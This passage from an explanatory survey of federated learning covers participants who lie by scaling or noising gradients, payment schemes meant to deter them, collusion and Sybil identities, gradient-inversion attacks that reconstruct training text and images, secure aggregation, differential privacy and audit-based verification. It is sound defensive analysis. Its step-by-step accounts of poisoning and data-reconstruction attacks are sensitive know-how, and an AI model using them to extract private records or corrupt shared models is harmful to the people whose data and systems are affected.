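where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with variance 1. The further a message is from the average, the noisier the answer its sender gets. Accuracy shaping, from the previous section, also uses a worse model as a penalty.

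Dorner and colleagues found a gap in their original theorem for this version while using a large language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer. They had overlooked that a participant could ignore the server's answer and use only its own estimate. The server's noise then couldn't hurt it, so it could add as much noise as it liked to its own message.

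For example, suppose ten firms care equally about their own error and their rivals' average error, and $C=1/40$. If a firm ignores the server's answer, its own error rises from 0.12 to 1. But if it also adds noise with a standard deviation above about 9.5, the harm to its rivals outweighs that loss. A fee avoids this problem because a firm owes it whether or not it uses the server's answer.

The corrected theorem limits the weight a participant may give its own estimate, to 31% in the example. Dorner and colleagues point out that a higher $C$ relaxes this limit, and with $C=1$ it rises to 92%. But honest messages also differ from the average, so honest firms get noisier answers too. At $C=1$, their error would be 0.55 instead of 0.12, which cancels much of the benefit of working together.

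### Pulling the model towards one's own data

Even participants who wish each other no harm may have a reason to lie. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who care only about how well the model works on their own data. In its example, four participants train a model with a single weight, $x$. If all four send honest gradients, training settles at $x=5/4$, where the average loss is lowest. If participant 1 triples its gradient, training settles at $x=15/16$ instead.

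| Participant | Loss | Loss at 5/4 (all honest) | Loss at 15/16 (participant 1 lies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2$ | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | $(x-1)^2+1$ | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | $3(x-2)^2+2$ | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | $(x-0.5)^2+3$ | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

The lie helps participant 1 and, by accident, participants 2 and 4, who also prefer a smaller $x$. Participant 3 loses more than the others gain. If participant 3 responded by tripling its gradient, training would settle at about 1.39, and participant 1 would have a loss of 1.94, which is worse than if both had been honest. Chakarov and colleagues find a similar result for estimating a mean in a large group. When everyone can scale their messages, they all have a larger error at equilibrium.

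Multiplying a gradient has the same effect as overstating the number of records, as hospital A did in the first section, but it also works when the server gives everyone equal weight. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, describe the general case. Let $p_k$ be participant $k$'s weight and $F_k$ its loss. If it multiplies every gradient by $\gamma$ and the others are honest, training minimises

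$$\sum_{j\ne k}p_jF_j(w)+\gamma p_kF_k(w).$$

A participant that multiplies its gradients by $\gamma$ raises its share of the total weight from $p_k$ to $\gamma p_k/(1+(\gamma-1)p_k)$. With a tenth of the weight, it gets a quarter by tripling its gradients and more than half by multiplying them by 11. As $\gamma$ grows, the shared model approaches the one the participant would train alone, so by choosing $\gamma$ it can pick any point between honest cooperation and leaving the federation.

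The best $\gamma$ for a participant depends on its data. In one simulation, one participant had 50 records and the other had 400. When their labels differed by 0.1 on average, the smaller participant did best with $\gamma$ slightly above 1, because it still needed the other's records. When they differed by 2, it did best with $\gamma$ as large as possible. Zhang, Wei and Berry conclude that participants with unusual data and relatively many records have the most reason to tamper or leave, but they base this on upper limits for the error, not the error itself.

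Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate how much a participant gains by lying when the group estimates a mean. With $N$ equal participants, one that multiplies all its gradients by $a$ eventually reduces its squared error to $(N/(a+N-1))^2$ of what it would have been under honest reporting. One of ten participants could therefore cut its squared error to a quarter by multiplying its gradients by 11.

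### Charging for harm or for length

Zhang, Wei and Berry's solution approximates the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool in economics that charges each participant for the harm its presence causes the others. In the example with four participants, the other three would choose $x=1.5$ without participant 1 and have a combined loss of 8. When participant 1 joins honestly, their loss rises to 8.31, so it pays 0.31. When it triples its gradient, their loss rises to 9.58, so it pays 1.58. Lying reduces its own loss by 0.68 but raises its payment by 1.27.

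VCG payments remove the incentive to lie, but the server has to work out what the model would have been without each participant. This takes another round of training per participant, though starting from the finished model makes it shorter. They also generally leave the server with a surplus.

Chakarov and colleagues use a much simpler charge, based on the length of the update:

$$p_i=C\Big(\lVert m_i\rVert^2-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\Big).$$

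A participant who sends longer updates than the others pays them, and the payments add up to zero. The payments guarantee honesty only approximately. The server chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and scales the payments by $C$, which is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so a smaller tolerance requires larger payments. The paper's printed limit on payments omits this factor of $1/\varepsilon$. If the losses are strongly convex and everyone else is honest, a participant's best update is within about $\varepsilon$ of its true gradient, and it can gain only an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/N$ by lying.

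Chakarov and colleagues tested the charge with three participants, each holding a third of the data. One of them amplified its gradients. A large enough charge made this unprofitable on FEMNIST and on a set of lines from Shakespeare. On Twitter posts, amplification barely helped even without the charge. The charge also worked with FedAvg and with the median, which already reduced the effect of amplification.

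The theorem allows participants to amplify their gradients, add noise, act at random or respond to earlier rounds, but not to shorten their gradients. In the four-participant example, the gradients at the honest optimum of 5/4 are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Participant 3 has the longest gradient, so it pays 17.3$C$ per round, while the other three receive money. If it halved its gradient, training would settle at 1. Its loss would rise by 1.3, but it would save 10$C$ in every round spent there. If $C$ is high or training is long, participant 3 would do better by understating its gradient.

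The theoretical payments can also become enormous. In the formula for $C$, each remaining round multiplies the charge by a factor that approaches $\sqrt2$ as the step size shrinks. Late in a long run, 100 remaining rounds would multiply it by about $10^{15}$. The proof is probably loose, since the experiments worked with a constant $C$. But this growth in the charge supports a criticism by Chen and Wang, who argue that neither this scheme nor the one from Dorner and colleagues puts a fixed limit on the total a participant can gain by lying as the number of rounds grows.

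Their own scheme does so without a server. Each participant keeps a model $\theta$ and exchanges it with its neighbours in a network. In every round, two neighbours compare how much each model's latest change differed from its previous one, measured by $\lVert\theta_{t+1}-2\theta_t+\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2$, and the one with the higher value pays the other in proportion to the difference between their values. Both already have the models needed to calculate the payment, so each can check it. For convex losses, Chen and Wang prove that the total gain from lying stays finite however long training lasts. In tests with five participants, two of whom manipulated their gradients, large payments made honesty the best choice. They acknowledge that a stronger guarantee requires larger payments, which might discourage participants from joining.

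### Paying for agreement

The charge for distance from the average is based on peer prediction, a method for getting honest ratings when nobody knows the right answer. The method pays people according to how well their ratings predict those of others. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to heterogeneous data, basing scores on the difference in generalisation error between pairs of participants.

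*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement between participants directly. One version of its rule, KFCA, uses only whether each participant says a given weight should go up or down. A pair of participants scores 1 if they agree about a weight and 0 if they don't. The rule then subtracts 1 if one participant's answer about one weight matches the other's answer about a different weight. This subtraction removes agreement by chance. A participant that always answers "up" matches others just as often when the answers are about different weights, so its expected reward is zero.

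An older rule, Correlated Agreement, rewards any pattern of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict. A participant that reverses all its answers still produces such a pattern. In an experiment by Witt and colleagues, one such participant damaged the model and received a full reward under the older rule, but a smaller one under KFCA.

KFCA needs an honest majority. Suppose honest answers are always correct, "up" and "down" are equally common, and a fraction $q$ of participants reverse every answer. Two honest participants, or two liars, each earn $1-0.5=0.5$ per comparison. An honest participant and a liar each earn $0-0.5=-0.5$. With random pairing, honest participants average $0.5-q$ and liars average $q-0.5$, so honesty earns more only while $q$ is below one half. Real answers are not always correct, but the proof requires each participant to be right more often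 than a coin toss. Witt and colleagues found that this condition held on digits and news articles, even when participants had very different mixes of labels.

However, a rule that scores only signs can't detect amplification, because a tripled gradient has the same signs as the original. To prevent amplification, the server would also have to ignore the lengths of updates when it combines them. A free-rider who replays last round's average might also earn a good score.

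### How payments get past the Byzantine limits

When some fixed share of participants is Byzantine, adding more participants can't reduce the error below a certain minimum (see the section on filtering). If 10% are Byzantine and each participant has 10,000 records with a standard deviation of 1, that minimum is on the order of 0.001. In the honest equilibrium from Dorner and colleagues, the error keeps shrinking as more participants join, and would be about 0.0001 with 10,000 participants if their data came from the same distribution.

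These results are compatible because the Byzantine limit concerns what a server can recover after false updates arrive, while payments give participants a reason not to send them. The server also doesn't need an honest majority at the start, because Dorner and colleagues' fee for estimating a mean makes adding noise unprofitable whatever the others do.

But the fee only works as a deterrent if every participant cares about the money. Suppose one of the ten firms is a saboteur who adds noise with a standard deviation of 100, and $C=1/40$. It pays a fee of 200, which would deter a rational firm. Each of its nine rivals receives about 22, which is too little to compensate them, because their squared error rises by 100 if they keep trusting the server.

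*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) makes the same point about another kind of mechanism. In Chen and Wang's scheme, a saboteur might even earn money by consistently sending very small gradients. A federation that expects both self-interested participants and saboteurs would therefore still need robust aggregation, which Dorner and colleagues describe as complementary to their fees.

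### When the incentives break down

To set $C$, the server's operator has to know how much a participant would gain by lying. The threshold of 1/80 applies when the liar values each unit of error among its rivals at one unit of money. If a market leader valued it at 50 units, $C$ would have to exceed 50/80. No formula gives a safe value for neural networks, and setting $C$ too high also makes payments larger for honest participants.

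The theory also assumes that participants care only about their average payment. A firm that can't afford one large loss, or that gets a bonus only above a certain score, may choose differently. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) looked for rules that keep honesty attractive for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, and found that no existing peer-prediction rule does this without strong assumptions. Participants may also settle on dishonest strategies even when an honest equilibrium exists, as human raters did in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues that Dorner and colleagues cite.

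Someone also has to collect the payments, which is easier with banks that can sign a contract before training begins than with phone owners who could leave without paying. In Chen and Wang's scheme, neighbours can verify how much they owe each other, but this doesn't force anyone to pay. Dorner and colleagues recommend using their scheme only with firms, partly because unpredictable bills would be unfair to individuals.

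For training over many rounds, the theorems of Dorner and colleagues cover only noise that averages out to zero, so they exclude backdoors and steady shifts such as those of Baruch and colleagues. The rewards in these models usually depend on overall accuracy, but a participant who wants a backdoor may value it far more than any effect on accuracy.

Collusion weakens the charge for distance quickly. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ participants secretly add the same shift to their messages and subtract its effect from the server's answer. Their shift moves the average towards them, so each colluder pays less, while honest participants pay more. If we repeat the earlier calculation for a group, the charge deters them only if

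$$C>\frac{k^2}{N(N-2k)}.$$

| Colluders among ten participants | Minimum $C$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | No value works |

If five of the ten participants collude, the colluders and the honest participants are equally far from the average, so nobody makes a net payment. If six collude, the honest minority pays the colluders. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to resist small groups but not ones large enough to move the average significantly. One party posing as several participants would have the same advantage as a group of colluders.

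Honest participants with unusual data can also owe money. The five honest hospitals from the section on filtering reported average stays of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 days. Under the charge for distance, the rehabilitation hospital with the 11-day average owes 32.5$C$, and the other four all receive money.

Dorner and colleagues prove that honest participants' payments average zero, but they assume that participants can't predict whether their data will be unusual. A rehabilitation hospital knows that its patients stay longer, so it would expect to pay repeatedly. It might therefore refuse to join, and the shared model would lose the data it has least of. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise keeping $C$ as low as possible. That would reduce the hospital's payments, but $C$ must still be high enough to stop everyone else from lying.

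## Does protecting privacy make dishonesty harder to catch?

Almost every defence discussed so far requires the server to see each participant's update. Krum compares the updates with each other, contribution scores rate each one, and the charge for distance from the average depends on how far away each message was. Participants have good reason to hide their updates from the server, because an update can reveal the records used to compute it.

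Participants also have to trust each other to some extent. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server sees every participant's weights, while each participant sees successive versions of the shared model. A curious hospital could therefore search those versions for traces of other hospitals' patients.

### How updates reveal data

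Suppose one neuron in a model's first layer computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from a patient's record $x$. If $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}=\delta x,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b}=\delta .$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the record. For a patient aged 70 who weighs 80 kg, with $\delta=-2$, the update contains −140, −160 and −2, and dividing −140 and −160 by −2 gives 70 and 80. If the participant trained on several records at once, the same division gives only a weighted average of them.

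Gradient inversion recovers training data from updates. In the most common version, the attacker starts with a random guess, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the real one. Membership inference only tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the records come from an HIV clinic, that alone could reveal a diagnosis. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that heterogeneity makes this easier.

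Unlike a merely curious server, a malicious one can change the model so that updates reveal more than they would in normal training. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that sorts records into bins. Suppose a hospital trains on patients aged 50, 70 and 85. The server has set three neurons to respond only to ages above 40, 60 and 80, and adjusted the next layer so that each record has the same $\delta$ in every neuron it activates. The first neuron's gradient includes all three patients, and the second's includes only the two older ones. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the 50-year-old's contribution, from which the server can recover the record by division.

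This manipulation leaves traces, such as several neurons with identical weights. Carletti and colleagues examined four recent attacks, some of which their inventors had described as stealthy, and found that participants could detect them from improbable weights or unusual changes in the loss and gradients. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) likewise concludes that such attacks can't be both highly effective and stealthy in realistic settings. A hospital could run these checks itself, but a phone's owner depends on the app to run them, and the app may come from the same company as the server.

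### How well the attacks work now

Images are now fairly hard to recover if the server is curious but follows the protocol. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker, with only one image per update and its label known. Of five modern image classifiers at ordinary resolution, only one yielded a partly recognisable picture. Small design choices mattered a great deal. The attack worked on only one of two same-sized networks that differed solely in whether normalisation came before or after each convolution.

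In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks by a curious server worked poorly, especially when participants trained for several steps before sending an update. They proved that an upper limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size and image resolution. But the total error over all pixels would grow at that rate even if the error in each pixel stayed the same, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

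Valadi and colleagues tested only images, and they did not consider malicious servers or attackers who already have a good model of what the private images look like. They describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmissions after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of patient records, so the results on images can't show whether the regulator was too cautious.

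Text is more exposed. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed film reviews from a single gradient computed on 16 of them, using a language model with 6 billion parameters. The reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, against 32 for an earlier method. *SOMP* still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. Fine-tuning only small LoRA matrices doesn't remove the risk, since *MineGrad* (2026) recovered words from two users' combined LoRA updates.

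*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) showed that a curious participant can recover whole sentences from others' training data without seeing anyone else's individual update. Like some poisoners, the participant works out the others' combined update from the change in the shared model. It then generates candidate sentences and checks whether each one's gradient appears in that update at a consistent strength across the sentence's words. Subtracting the gradients of confirmed sentences makes the remaining ones easier to find.

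In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 short sentences. The attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 100 after repeated subtraction, with no false matches. The model had only 160 million parameters, and the full attack works only on a particular type of language model.

Recovery fell towards zero as the combined update covered more text, up to 65,536 tokens in the largest tests. A Gboard round of 6,500 phones would cover about ten times as many tokens even if each phone contributed just 100. This attack is therefore a more plausible threat to a few organisations fine-tuning a model on small batches than to a federation of phones.

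### Hiding each update in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), every pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum. If $s_{u,v}$ is the mask shared by participants $u$ and $v$, participant $u$ sends

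$$y_u=x_u+\sum_{v>u}s_{u,v}-\sum_{v<u}s_{v,u}\pmod R .$$

Calculating modulo $R$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $R$, which makes every masked value equally likely. In the example of the three hospitals with average stays of 2, 4 and 6 days, suppose $R=100$. Hospitals A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 55.

| Hospital | True value | Calculation | Sent to the server |
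|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 37 + 81 = 120 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 − 37 + 55 = 22 | 22 |
| C | 6 | 6 − 81 − 55 = −130 | 70 |
| Sum | 12 | | 112, which leaves 12 |

If A disconnects before sending its value, its masks no longer cancel, and B and C's values add up to 92 instead of 10. To allow for this, each participant splits the key to its masks into shares and gives them to the others beforehand. Enough of these shares can reconstruct A's masks, 37 and 81. Adding these to 92 gives 210, which leaves a remainder of 10.

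A server could abuse this by pretending that A had disconnected. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask and shares that too. The others help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both for the same participant.

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that masking would multiply the data sent by 1.73 for 1,024 participants with about a million weights each, and by 1.98 for 16,384 participants with 17 million weights each. Reconstructing masks after participants disconnect takes more work as the federation grows, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this as a major bottleneck.

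Secure aggregation doesn't stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, because the participant carrying it out uses only the combined update. A malicious server can also get around it. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that puts one real user in a round with fake participants. The server knows what the fake participants sent, so it can subtract their values to recover the real user's update. This is plausible, since Google researchers had already put 189 fake devices into Gboard's training for a research project. Bonawitz and colleagues require a public registry of identities to prevent such attacks, but it helps only if someone checks who is registering.

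The server can learn one participant's update without using fake participants. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends a normal model to its target and a broken one to everyone else. The broken model produces a gradient of zero on any data, so the sum of the updates equals the target's update. The attack works regardless of the number of participants or the strength of the cryptography. Participants could prevent it by checking that they all received the same model, but phones usually communicate through the server, so they would need signed messages that the server can't alter.

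### What the server can no longer check

A sum is enough to compute a plain average but not to run most defences against dishonesty. In the earlier example of seven hospitals, five honestly reported 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 days and two lied with 60 and 90. The sum is 175, which the server would also receive if all seven had honestly reported 25. The median of the actual reports is 5, but it would be 25 if every hospital had reported 25, so the server can't work out the median from the sum. Krum needs the distances between updates, which can't be calculated from the sum either.

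Contribution scores have the same problem. One common method compares the model with and without a given participant. The server would need the sum of the updates with and without that participant's, and subtracting one from the other would reveal the update that the privacy protection is meant to hide.

Secure aggregation also hides who sent what. An operator who notices that the model has suddenly got worse still can't tell which participant to exclude or charge. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described this conflict in 2019 and mentioned a partial workaround, which approximates the geometric median by running secure aggregation several times. It left open which other robust rules could work efficiently on hidden updates.

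### Checking updates without seeing them

The server can put participants into groups, run secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group sums. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) proposes this compromise. The method needs no new cryptography, but one attacker can corrupt a group's sum. If 10 of 100 participants are attackers and the groups are random, about 42% of groups of five will contain at least one attacker. With groups of ten, about 67% will, and because that is more than half, the median of the group sums is no longer safe. Smaller groups resist attackers better but hide each update among fewer others.

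A participant can prove that its hidden update is no larger than a set limit. It first sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the participant from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* notes that the server can't simply ask participants to limit their updates, because malicious ones would ignore the request.

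In the hospital example, the limit has to be at least 11 days to admit the rehabilitation hospital. A limit of 11 stops the liars from sending 60 and 90, but if each sends 11, the average still rises from the true 5 days to 6.7. If each sends −11, it falls to 0.4. A range proof could also require every value to be positive, and the average could then fall only to about 3.6. These proofs cap how far a liar can move the average, but they don't check whether the update is true. A free-rider who returns the model unchanged would pass, and so would many backdoors, since norm bounding hardly reduced targeted attacks in the FLPoison benchmark.

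Proofs add much more overhead than masks. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires a separate commitment for every weight. A commitment typically takes 32 bytes, so a model with a million weights would need about 32 megabytes of commitments, not counting the proofs, compared with 2 megabytes for the update at 16 bits per weight. *Armadillo* (2025) supports up to 5,000 participants but limits every entry in an update to between −6 and 6 so that the sum doesn't overflow. It is meant for small models for phones, and large language models are out of scope.

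Some systems also have to abandon the round when they detect cheating. *Armadillo* mentions two earlier designs, RoFL and one version of ACORN, as examples. A saboteur could stop training in such a system by repeatedly submitting invalid updates. In *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022), the servers instead leave out any update that fails the check and add up the rest.

**Robust rules on secret shares.** With two servers, each participant can split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each. For example, a hospital could split 11 into 70 and 41, which add up to 111 and leave 11 after division by 100. Neither part reveals anything on its own, but the servers can jointly calculate the distances between updates, which is all Krum needs. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) takes this approach and claims very low communication overhead. *ByzSecAgg*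 (2023) uses a similar method with one server, where the participants hold the shares, and selects updates with MultiKrum.

The first design protects privacy only if the two servers don't share what they receive. Both designs reveal the distances between updates. If each update were a single number, as in the hospital example, the distances and the sum would narrow the reports down to two possible sets, one the mirror image of the other. With millions of weights, the distances reveal much less, though they still show whose data are unusual. Krum also makes the same mistakes when the updates are hidden, so it would still choose the report of 2 days when the two liars each send 1.

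Gboard's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted examples to protected hardware, avoids much of the conflict between protecting privacy and catching dishonesty. A program inside the hardware could compare individual contributions without showing them to the operator. The design can be practical, since Gboard's English model trained faster than its predecessor, although the available figures don't separate the hardware's overhead from the effects of other changes. Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the hardware can't verify that the uploaded text is genuine.

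### What noise protects and what it hides

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but doesn't limit what the sum reveals. Differential privacy does. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two sets of participants $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one member and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one person's participation can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this, the system clips every update to a maximum length and adds random noise.

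This also limits poisoning. Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance in 1% of training runs. One attacker could raise that to at most 2.7%, whatever update it sent. But each additional attacker multiplies the limit by another 2.7, so with five attackers it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The limit also depends on someone reliably clipping the attackers' updates and adding the noise.

Boenisch and colleagues distinguish three versions according to who adds the noise. The table assumes 10,000 participants, updates clipped to length 1, and a privacy target that requires noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each weight of the protected total or update.

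| Version | Who adds the noise | Noise in each update | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | None | 0.0001 |
| Distributed | Each participant adds a small part | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Local | Each participant adds the full amount | 1 | 0.01 |

Central noise reduces accuracy the least but requires a trusted server. Distributed noise reduces accuracy by the same amount and works with secure aggregation, but it assumes that most participants are honest. If the server surrounds a user with fake participants that add no noise, that user has only a hundredth of the intended protection. Boenisch and colleagues used this weakness to reconstruct images and text. Local noise protects users even from a malicious server, but it makes the average 100 times noisier.

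Local noise also makes cheating much easier to hide. In a model with a million weights, the noise added to each update has a length of about 1,000, while the honest update itself has a length of at most 1. A free-rider could therefore send only noise, and the server couldn't detect it by checking the length. A server that accepts honest updates of length 1,000 must also accept forged ones of that length. An attacker who leaves out the noise and puts all of that length into one harmful direction has at least 1,000 times the influence of an honest participant. Noise also increases the spread of honest updates, which allows the small shifts described by Baruch and colleagues to grow. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 1, adding local noise with a standard deviation of 3 lets attackers shift the median by about 4.5 instead of 1.4.

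It's less clear how much noise prevents reconstruction. In Shrikanth and colleagues' tests, even the smallest amount reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero, while clipping alone had no effect. But *SPEAR++* (2025), an attack on a simpler type of network, still worked with differential privacy noise. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) finds that standard robustness and privacy measures can even increase leakage to a participant who sends false updates to learn about other people's data.

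Participants could in principle use cryptography to generate the right amount of noise together, so that neither the server nor a few dishonest participants could leave it out. Boenisch and colleagues consider this promising, but they found that known methods require too much communication to be practical for updates as large as a neural network's.

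## Can strangers be made to prove that they did the work?

A bank that forges its updates risks breaching a contract, and anyone who wants to forge a phone's updates has to get past the phone's security. Neither obstacle exists when training is open to anyone with a suitable computer. Several groups trained language models this way in 2025 and 2026. They needed to know how many separate people controlled their participants, and whether those people had done the computation they wanted to be paid for.

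### One person, many names

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions.

Suppose newcomers have to solve a puzzle that takes up an ordinary computer's full capacity. An attacker with ten times that capacity can solve ten puzzles at once and join under ten names. If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even a slow computer can solve one after another and join under any number of names.

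False names undermine the guarantees of robust aggregation, which all depend on a limit to the fraction of participants who are Byzantine. The median tolerates any minority of attackers, but one attacker with 100 false names among 100 honest participants is not a minority. If honest participants' data differ so much that the breakdown point is one-fifth, 25 false names are enough. False names also defeat the charge for distance from the average, just as collusion does.

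Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed a defence called FoolsGold in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They reasoned that false participants working towards one goal will send more similar updates than honest participants with different data. The server therefore adds up each participant's updates over time and measures the similarity of every pair of totals as the cosine of the angle between them. In simplified form, the weight given to a participant's updates is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other participant. If an honest participant's closest match has a similarity of 0.1, its weight is 0.9. Ten false participants who send identical updates all get a weight of zero, so adding more of them doesn't help the attacker.

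But false participants can add noise that cancels out. If two of them want to push the model in the direction (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their similarity is −0.8, so they seem to be working against each other, but their updates add up to (2, 0). In a large model, more pairs can add noise in other directions, and participants from different pairs then have a similarity of only 0.1. FoolsGold was designed to counter this trick by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output, which leaves less room for noise.

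FoolsGold also does nothing against a lone attacker, and it penalises honest participants who have similar data. This makes it poorly suited to open training of language models, where participants usually all train on samples of the same text.

### Putting a price on a name

A system can instead make each name expensive. If participants have to leave a deposit of $1,000, an attacker needs $100,000 for 100 names. The attacker loses that money only if somebody can prove misconduct, so how well deposits deter attacks depends on how well the system can check participants' behavior. With hardware attestation, a protected chip signs a statement about the device and the program it is running. Each name then costs at least as much as a device.

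Admission control brings back Douceur's central authority. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that the company Pluralis used to train a language model on volunteers' computers. They call participation permissionless, but a service called the Authorizer must first admit each computer. It requires an account, tests the computer's memory and connection, and checks that the computer runs an unmodified copy of the training program. It then issues a short-lived signed credential. Other participants can verify this credential themselves, and Pluralis can expel a computer by refusing to renew its credential.

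None of this guarantees that each person uses only one name. The training run had 330 volunteer computers but only 176 operators. Expelling an account also achieves little if its owner can easily open another.

### Repeating some of the work

The most direct check is to repeat a participant's computation and compare the results. This requires access to the participant's data, so it can't be done with a hospital that keeps its records private. Open training projects avoid the problem by using public text.

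Repeating everything would double the cost, but random checks can be enough if cheats have something to lose. Suppose a worker can save an amount $s$ by cheating on a job. The checker audits each job with probability $p$, and a worker caught cheating loses a deposit $D$ and gains nothing from that job. On average, cheating earns $(1-p)s-pD$, so honesty pays when

$$pD>(1-p)s .$$

For example, suppose a job costs $10 in computing and a worker could save $8 by using a smaller model.

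| Share of jobs audited | Deposit must exceed | Average cost of auditing a job by repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $72 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $152 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $792 | $0.10 |

The same condition applies to a worker who cheats on every job until caught. With 5% of jobs audited, the worker cheats undetected on 19 jobs on average, saves $152 and then loses the deposit. If audit results arrive late, the deposit also has to cover whatever the worker saves in the meantime.

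This calculation applies only to people who cheat to save money. A saboteur who needs only one false result to be accepted has a 95% chance of success when the checker audits 5% of jobs, and may be willing to risk the deposit.

A server can protect the model by giving every job to several workers and taking a majority vote on their results. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) explains that recovering the exact result despite $q$ liars takes $2q+1$ copies of each job. With five liars, each job must be done eleven times, so training takes eleven times as much computation.

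Some schemes use fewer copies and limit the damage by controlling which workers share the same jobs. Suppose 15 workers process 25 batches of data, with three copies of each. If the server divides the workers into five groups of three and gives each group its own five batches, two liars in one group can outvote the third member and corrupt a fifth of the results. The server could instead arrange the batches in a five-by-five grid and give five workers a row each, five a column each and five a diagonal each (wrapping around at the edges). Any two workers then share at most one batch, so two liars can corrupt only one result in 25. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy use a similar arrangement, which reduced the share of corrupted gradients by more than 36% on average compared with the best earlier method.

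*Verde* (2025), by Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, describes a dispute protocol that needs only two workers to do the same job. It was designed for Gensyn, a company that is building a market for machine-learning computation. If the workers agree, the system accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee asks both for a fingerprint of the model halfway through training. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement started in the second half; otherwise, it started in the first. The referee keeps halving the interval until it finds the first step on which the workers disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. It then searches within that step for the first operation with different results, and recalculates that operation to see who is right.

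The referee does very little work, but the training still takes twice as much computation, and at least one of the two workers must be honest. If one person runs both workers under different names, that person can submit the same false result twice and no dispute starts. Majority votes have the same weakness.

### When honest machines disagree

Two honest participants can get different results from the same calculation, because computers round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order of addition depends on the chip and the software. Small differences then spread through the rest of the computation.

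Different chips can produce slightly different results for the same work. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when a single digit changes, so comparing fingerprints would make honest workers appear dishonest. *Verde* fixes the order of the operations so that different chips produce identical results. This loses some of the speed gained by letting each chip use its own order.

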